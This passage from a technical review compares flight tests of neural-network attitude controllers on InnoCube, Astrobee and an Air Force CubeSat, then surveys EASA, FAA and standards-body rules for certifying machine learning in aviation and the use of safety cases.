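The network succeeded 13 times out of 13 and the existing controller 5 times, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. After settling, the network kept its error below 1 degree until the next manoeuvre, while the existing controller sometimes drifted out again by as much as 2.6 degrees. However, the existing controller's wheel commands were smoother.

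The comparison is nevertheless a poor test of neural networks against conventional control. InnoCube's most demanding task needed an accuracy of only 17 degrees, so the engineers who wrote the existing controller had not tried to reach 1 degree. They had tuned it by hand in simulation and had not adjusted it since launch. Djebko and colleagues acknowledge this and plan a comparison with a properly tuned controller.

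Judging by the published numbers, InnoCube's controller may not correct small errors about the satellite's long axis, which tuning might fix. The satellite is long and thin, so it takes less torque to turn it about that axis, and the controller's constants for it are only a fifth as large as for the other two. For an error of 1 degree about the long axis, the controller commands about 0.000007 newton-metres. In the simulator, the smallest torque a wheel can deliver is 0.000015 newton-metres. If that figure is right, the wheel may not respond until the error exceeds 2 degrees. The controller's largest errors after settling were all about the same axis, which would be consistent with this explanation if that was the long axis. An engineer could raise the constant that multiplies the error, or add a term that grows for as long as an error persists.

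Lu and colleagues describe a simulation study that gives a better idea of how a learned controller does in a fair comparison with a conventional one. The study tested both over a range of values for the spacecraft's resistance to turning. The learned controller did slightly better than a conventional controller with one fixed tuning for the whole range, and about as well as one that engineers had tuned for each case. In that study, the network's advantage was that nobody had to retune it.

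The time limits also affected the results. For safety and power reasons, unsupervised experiments on InnoCube could last no more than 15 minutes, which left two minutes for each repeated manoeuvre and two and a half for each varied one. To succeed, a manoeuvre had to include 15 steady seconds, so a controller that needed 110 seconds to settle would have failed the repeated manoeuvres. Some of the existing controller's failed manoeuvres may therefore have succeeded with more time.

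The team also measured both controllers' accuracy with the same gyroscopes that the controllers used for steering. Early in the mission, the team had found that the reading about one axis needed a correction of 0.76 degrees per second. If an error of 0.01 degrees per second remained after the correction, the satellite would drift by 1.2 degrees in two minutes while its computer showed it on target. The comparison between the two controllers is still acceptable, because both relied on the same readings. But "within 1 degree" describes the satellite's estimate of where it was pointing, and the true error may have been larger.

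The Safety Cage never had to switch off the network. That is a good result for the network, but it means the Cage's ability to rescue the satellite has not been tested in flight.

### A rescue on the space station

A monitor had to intervene in an earlier flight, on 27 May 2025, when the US Naval Research Laboratory let a neural network fly Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that uses fans to move through the air of the space station. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) report in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)* that the test lasted about seven minutes and included eight manoeuvres.

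During the first docking attempt, the robot's position error exceeded a set limit. The onboard software detected this and switched to the robot's usual controller, which held the robot where it was. A human operator then started a second attempt with the network, and this one succeeded.

Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause, but suspect that the robot's estimate of its own position was wrong. If so, the fallback controller was using the same faulty estimate as the network. The fallback kept the robot still this time, but might not have if the estimate had been drifting quickly. In their data, the network also steered less accurately than the usual controller.

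### The Air Force flight

AFRL (2026) announced in July that a neural network had controlled the orientation of a CubeSat within a single orbit and without human intervention. In October, Hobbs and colleagues published a case study of what is almost certainly the same flight. Both accounts describe a network trained by reinforcement learning that pointed a CubeSat while avoiding a hazard, with a watchdog and guardrails as safety systems. The case study also builds on AFRL research, and an AFRL engineer co-wrote it. But neither account names the satellite or mentions the other account.

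According to the case study, the network chose where the satellite should point, and a conventional controller worked out how to turn the wheels. Its role was therefore more limited than that of InnoCube's network, although the announcement describes it as directly commanding the spacecraft's orientation. A bad choice could still point a sensor at the Sun, but the network could not make the satellite shake or spin up by sending erratic torques.

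The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a chosen direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. Before the flight, the team ran thousands of tests in a simulator based on textbook equations, including searches for conditions that would make the network fail. They then used a more detailed model of the satellite.

The network was then tested ten times on the same type of processor as the satellite's, connected to a simulator that responded to each command. These tests exposed two mistakes: the network sent new directions too often for the satellite to settle between them, and the directions themselves were calculated incorrectly. Both are ordinary integration problems, not specific to neural networks, that testing each part separately can easily miss.

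In the last stage before launch, the team ran eight tests that added real reaction wheels and a copy of the satellite's attitude control board. They injected no sensor or wheel faults and did not measure the force the wheels produced. So the tests checked whether the network worked with healthy hardware, but not what it would do if a wheel stopped responding, as happened on InnoCube.

The flight closely matched the ground tests. For most of the test, the simulated and real orientations differed by less than 5 degrees, with the largest differences just after big turns. The team made this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. This is a fair way to check a simulator, but it is easier than predicting the flight beforehand, when the satellite's exact starting motion is unknown.

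### Did the watchdog see the problem coming?

The flight also tested a watchdog called BetterNet, a statistical model that uses values inside the neural network to estimate the chance that the satellite will meet both of its pointing requirements. It has little in common with a watchdog timer. Engineers fitted the model to simulated runs before the flight.

About 1,250 seconds into the test, the satellite stopped meeting the 30-degree requirement because it was turning to avoid the Sun. BetterNet's estimate had begun to fall at about 900 seconds. A warning nearly six minutes ahead would leave time to switch to another controller or tell an operator.

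It is less clear whether BetterNet detected a weakness in the network. If the Sun comes within 15 degrees of the chosen direction, even a perfect controller cannot satisfy both requirements, and Hobbs and colleagues describe the network's turn away as correct. The problem might therefore have been in the task. In low orbit, the Sun's direction can shift by about 22 degrees in 350 seconds relative to the satellite's path, but engineers can calculate that shift in advance, so a much simpler program could have predicted the problem.

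A better test would be a case in which the network chooses badly when a good option is available. The flight also included only one missed requirement. To judge whether the warning is reliable, operators would need to know how often the estimate falls when nothing goes wrong, and how far it has to fall before it should trigger a response.

The watchdog and the guardrails ran in what AFRL calls "shadow mode", calculating how they would respond without being able to change what the satellite did. This is a sensible way to test a new monitor, because a false alarm does no harm. But it can't show whether a handover to another controller would work, or whether the satellite would behave well after the guardrails altered a command. Hobbs and colleagues have left the guardrail results for a later paper.

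### What a few successful manoeuvres can show

One successful flight shows that a network trained only in simulation can control a real satellite, but showing that it will do so reliably takes far more evidence. If InnoCube's network failed in one manoeuvre out of five, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing 13 without a failure. The December results are therefore compatible with a failure rate of almost 20 percent, although the true rate may be much lower.

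Even that calculation assumes that future manoeuvres will resemble the ones in the test. All 13 took place within three days on one satellite whose gyroscopes appeared healthy, and seven were the same turn. Simulations can cover far more conditions, but they can't test the effects of anything the simulator leaves out. The flights are most useful for checking the simulator, because engineers can add any unexpected wheel delays or magnetic disturbances to the next round of training.

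More flying would also help, and a realistic amount could support modest claims. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the network fails in no more than one manoeuvre in 1,000 would take about 3,000 manoeuvres without a failure. At two minutes each, that is 100 hours, or 400 of InnoCube's 15-minute sessions. Regulators expect far lower failure rates of airliners, too low for any practical amount of testing to demonstrate.

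InnoCube's operators could test the Safety Cage's response much sooner. They could temporarily lower the 20-degree limit, or feed the monitor a false reading as the Remote Agent team did on Deep Space 1, and check that the satellite stops safely. The risk would be small on a satellite that can tumble without running out of power. A few such tests would provide direct evidence about the Safety Cage, which hundreds more successful turns would not.

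## What certification rules ask of machine learning

The InnoCube team could largely decide for itself how much testing its network needed because nobody was on board, but an aircraft manufacturer has to convince a regulator before passengers fly. Regulators are still working out what evidence to accept for machine learning. Most of the new rules are drafts, and the first ones exclude the most critical uses.

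### Requirements that nobody wrote

Aviation's software rules assume that engineers specify a program's behaviour in requirements and can trace each requirement to code. For example, a conventional program that monitors a satellite's reaction wheel for a worn bearing might have to raise an alarm when the motor draws 20 percent more current than normal for ten seconds. A reviewer can find the lines of code that do this and check both numbers.

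A learned wheel-fault detector might have 5,000 weights, set by training on recordings of healthy and worn wheels. Its developers can still require it to find 95 percent of worn bearings, but the recordings take the place of a written description of what a worn bearing looks like. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, lists this among the main obstacles to approval, because the intended behaviour emerges from training instead of from written statements. If the recordings include no cold wheels, the effect is the same as a missing requirement, but reviewers have no document in which they could notice the gap.

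The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its main guidance on machine learning in March 2024, as Issue 02 of a concept paper. EASA keeps written requirements for the whole system and adds "learning assurance" for the learned part. Learning assurance is planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The trained component should then meet its requirements, perform well on new data (generalisation) and tolerate disturbances (robustness).

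### Following a wheel-fault detector

The wheel-fault detector is simple enough to show what each step involves, although EASA does not certify satellites. Suppose the detector uses one minute of wheel speed, motor current and temperature readings to calculate the probability that the bearing is worn.

The developers first define the operating domain of the whole satellite, then that of the detector. The satellite's domain might be five years in low orbit, in sunlight and in shadow. The detector's domain needs numerical ranges, such as temperatures from −10 to 50 °C and wheel speeds up to 6,000 revolutions per minute. Combinations of these conditions also matter, because cold, thick lubricant can make a healthy wheel draw as much current as a worn one. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA gives only limited guidance on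 deriving a component's domain from the whole system's.

The developers then have to justify their data. If they divide temperatures and speeds into six ranges each, and count healthy and worn wheels separately, they have 72 combinations to cover. A set of 100,000 recordings could still contain no worn wheel that was both cold and fast. The test data must also be independent of the training data. If recordings of the same wheel appear in both, the detector may score well by recognising the wheel instead of the wear. Suppose the developers have 40 worn wheels and keep ten for the final test. Few wheels wear out in orbit, so engineers would probably have damaged most of the 40 on purpose, and they would need to show that this damage resembles real wear.

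During training, developers record which data, code and settings produced each version of the model, so they can trace a later mistake to its source. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA prefers evidence that relies as little as possible on the training software. Developers who want credit for the training process itself have to qualify its tools.

Verifying the trained model includes putting a number on how well it generalises. Suppose the detector finds the fault in all ten test wheels. If it would miss a share p of all worn wheels, its chance of passing that test is (1 − p)¹⁰. The largest p that would still pass 5 percent of the time is given by

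(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

The developers can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the detector misses no more than 26 percent of worn wheels. Thousands of recordings of each test wheel barely help, because they all show the same bearing. To bring the figure down to 1 percent, the detector would have to catch about 300 worn wheels without a miss. The formal methods used on the collision-avoidance networks can prove how the detector responds to small changes in its inputs, but they can't make up for testing too few wheels.

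The network in the satellite may also differ from the one that passed these tests. If the developers convert the weights to 8-bit integers, a worn wheel that scored 0.52 might now score 0.49, below an alarm threshold of 0.50. They need to run the test recordings again on the type of processor the satellite uses, and check the network's timing as well as its outputs.

Monitoring continues as long as the detector is in use. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. If false alarms rise from one a month to one a day as the lubricant ages, operators will notice. Missed faults are harder to monitor because they are discovered only when a wheel fails. When performance falls, engineers retrain the detector on the ground and release the new weights as a documented change. EASA's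 current proposal does not permit a certified system to keep learning in operation.

### What Europe has settled so far

Aviation software has development assurance levels based on the severity of a failure, from A for catastrophic to D for minor. Issue 02 allows supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, only at levels C and D, and unsupervised learning only at level D. In an aircraft, a wheel-fault detector trained on labelled recordings could therefore reach level C, but an autoencoder trained on unlabelled telemetry would be limited to level D, even if it found more faults.

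EASA says it set these restrictions because there is little operating experience and there are no accepted methods yet for meeting some of the harder objectives, such as the limits on generalisation error for unsupervised learning. It plans to revisit the restrictions as experience grows. Until then, developers also can't assign a learned item a lower level than the component around it, as they sometimes can with conventional parts.

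A separate scale describes how much authority the system has. At Level 1 it assists a person who decides and acts. At Level 2 it can act by itself, but a person oversees it and can override it. At Level 3 it has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely or is not involved. A wheel-fault detector that only sends a message is Level 1. One that switches to a spare wheel while an operator supervises is Level 2.

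None of EASA's documents on machine learning was a binding rule by September 2026:

| Document | Date | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | March 2024 | Supervised and unsupervised learning, Levels 1 and 2 | Published guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | The same, written as detailed specifications | Comments closed in March 2026, responses pending |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 | Draft, comments closed in August 2026 |
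| Second proposal | Planned for 2026 | Applies the general rules to each branch of aviation | Still to come |

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) is the source for the status of the two rule proposals. An NPA, or notice of proposed amendment, is EASA's usual first step towards a rule. The second proposal is a large job because EASA's plan for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, from pilot licensing to drones.

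A controller like InnoCube's network falls outside the 2025 proposal. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers only supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2. InnoCube's network was trained by reinforcement learning and steered with nobody able to intervene during a manoeuvre. Proposed Issue 03 is EASA's first attempt at guidance for that combination, but it is far from being a rule. EASA (2026) describes it as a "vector of exploration".

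Manufacturers can still apply for approval in the meantime. EASA uses its concept papers to write special conditions for individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* builds on EASA's framework because the regulator considers the existing specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for machine learning.

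### How the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI that include risk management, data quality and human oversight. These apply to AI in aircraft only indirectly, because the European Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to that duty. Aircraft manufacturers will therefore meet the Act's requirements through aviation law, and EASA remains the authority they must satisfy. The Act treats cars similarly, through the rules for approving new vehicle types.

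The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable and the treatment of machinery. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the high-risk requirements by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses that the Act lists individually, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

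How the Act applies to the same bearing-fault detector now depends on where it is used. As a safety component in a city's water supply, it would be on the list of individual uses and would have to comply from December 2027. In a factory robot, it would come under the machinery regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must copy the high-risk requirements into that regulation, with effect by 2 August 2028. In an aircraft, it would have no single compliance date, because the requirements take effect as EASA and the Commission finish each aviation rule. Spacecraft are not on the Act's list of regulated products.

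### The American approach and the joint standard

In the US, the FAA began with individual projects instead of a general framework. An applicant proposes a learned function under the existing rules, then works with the FAA to settle whatever is new about it in an "issue paper". Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such project at Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. A small neural network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots, replacing a calculation that needed much more computing power. Collins chose this function because it is level D and the pilots make the decision, so Collins and the FAA could work out what evidence a network needs without much risk. The FAA approved the resulting issue paper.

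Like EASA, the FAA will at first accept only networks whose weights stay fixed in service. It calls these "learned" AI, as opposed to "learning" AI. Most distinctively, it expects applicants to set requirements for six properties of the finished network, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and how completely the data cover the valid inputs, and to show that the installed system meets those requirements. For the wheel-fault detector, a sensitivity requirement might be that a 1 percent change in measured current never changes the calculated probability by more than 0.02.

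Manufacturers want one standard that both regulators accept, as both accept DO-178C for ordinary software. A joint committee created in 2019 by the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE has been writing one, ED-324/ARP6983. The draft went out for comment in August 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The draft's distinctive requirement is that developers check that the trained model keeps its performance once installed. They must do this after integrating the hardware and software, because testing the items separately can't show it.

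The first version of the standard covers only levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. It does not cover reinforcement learning either. In mid-2025 EUROCAE planned a report, due in June 2027, on what the standard would need to add to cover it.

EASA worried that the draft would arrive too late for its own rulemaking, and the FAA objected that the draft puts more weight on the development process than on the model that ends up in the aircraft. The FAA's objection matters because two teams could follow the same process with different random starting weights and get networks that fail on different wheels. The evidence about the process would be identical, so telling the networks apart would require evidence about each one.

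### Spacecraft, cars and factories

Uncrewed spacecraft have no equivalent of the FAA or EASA for their control software. In Europe, the customer usually decides which of the shared European space standards go into the contract. Since November 2024, that collection has included a machine learning handbook, which gives advice on building reliable learned functions and verifying them alongside the ordinary software standards. The handbook contains no requirements, so a supplier has to follow its advice only if the customer writes it into the contract.

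In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which extends existing road-vehicle safety standards, including ISO 26262, to AI. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard and must later convert to one or withdraw. Developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 must write an assurance argument that explains why their evidence is enough to show that the AI system is safe.

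Rules for industrial plants are further behind. ISO/IEC 22440, a planned set of specifications on AI in safety functions, was still in draft in 2025. It builds on ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that classifies each use of AI by its role and by how well existing safety standards fit the technology. The role depends, for example, on whether the AI can make a safety decision automatically or whether other parts keep it from affecting the safety function. In the best technology class, existing standards apply as they stand, in the middle one they need additional measures, and in the worst no known measures are enough. The worst class is useful because it gives engineers an official reason to refuse a proposed use of AI.

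### The safety case

The assurance argument that ISO/PAS 8800 requires is a form of safety case, a structured argument from evidence to the claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. The main claim rests on smaller ones, each with its own evidence. Suppose the main claim is that a worn bearing will not make a satellite lose control:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
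|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most 26 percent of worn bearings | It found the fault in ten test wheels out of ten | Wheels damaged in a laboratory may differ from wheels that wear out in orbit |
| A range check on motor current catches the rest in time | Tests on recordings of past failures | A bearing may seize without drawing extra current first |
| A false alarm does no harm | The detector can send messages but can't switch off a wheel | Operators may believe a false alarm and switch off a healthy wheel |

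Laying out the argument this way makes it easier to see where it is weakest, which a list of completed learning-assurance steps would not show. The detector's 26 percent would be alarming on its own, but here the range check matters more, and extra effort should probably go into the second row.

A serious weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire, largely because those involved had assumed from the start that an aircraft with such a long record was safe. A reviewer should therefore look for evidence against each claim, which is the purpose of the last column in the table.

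### Can process evidence support the most critical uses?

People who want to extend learning assurance to levels A and B can point out that conventional software at those levels also flies without a measured failure rate, so demanding one from a neural network seems unfair. On this view, the present limits reflect inexperience, which low-risk uses will gradually reduce. EASA's plan to revisit its restrictions is consistent with this view.

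Reviewers of conventional software can read a requirement and the code that implements it, and judge whether the reasoning is right. For a learned component, they can judge the data and the training procedure, but they can't read the rule it learned. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a good development process justifies claiming very low failure rates even for ordinary code, and that doubt is stronger when reviewers have less to examine.

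Operating experience also builds up slowly. If 1,000 aircraft with a learned component each fly 3,000 hours a year for ten years, they collect 30 million hours. If the component never failed, engineers could be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below one in 10 million hours. That just meets the target for a hazardous failure, but it is a hundred times higher than the target for a catastrophic one. Retraining the network, which in-service monitoring is meant to prompt, restarts the count of hours.

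The alternative is to keep the learned part at a low level of criticality and put simpler protection around it, as with the range check on the wheel-fault detector. EASA's framework allows for this through safety risk mitigation, one of its four building blocks, which covers cases where developers can't open the "black box" far enough to meet the other objectives. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further. It told Halldale that systems whose decisions nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical use, and that humans must remain the sole decision-makers. Pilots have an obvious interest in that conclusion. Their objection to opaque systems is stronger than their objection to automatic ones, because the latter would also make it hard to justify Auto GCAS, which takes control without the pilot's approval and has saved lives.

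For levels A and B, simple protection is currently easier to justify wherever it is possible, because engineers can verify it with methods that regulators already accept. Proofs about the installed network could reduce that advantage for small networks with a few well-understood inputs, and they would also address the FAA's objection to relying on process.

Certification is hardest for functions that no simple check can verify. One example is a network that finds the runway in a camera image, since a program that could reliably tell when the network was wrong would itself have to find the runway. A camera running at 30 frames a second records 30 million frames in about 12 days, but these are weaker evidence than their number suggests because neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. Thirty million separate landings would be much stronger evidence, but no manufacturer has that many before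 certification. Until better evidence exists, an aircraft that uses such a network needs a second source of position, such as satellite navigation or a radio landing beam, or a pilot who can see the runway and has time to take over.
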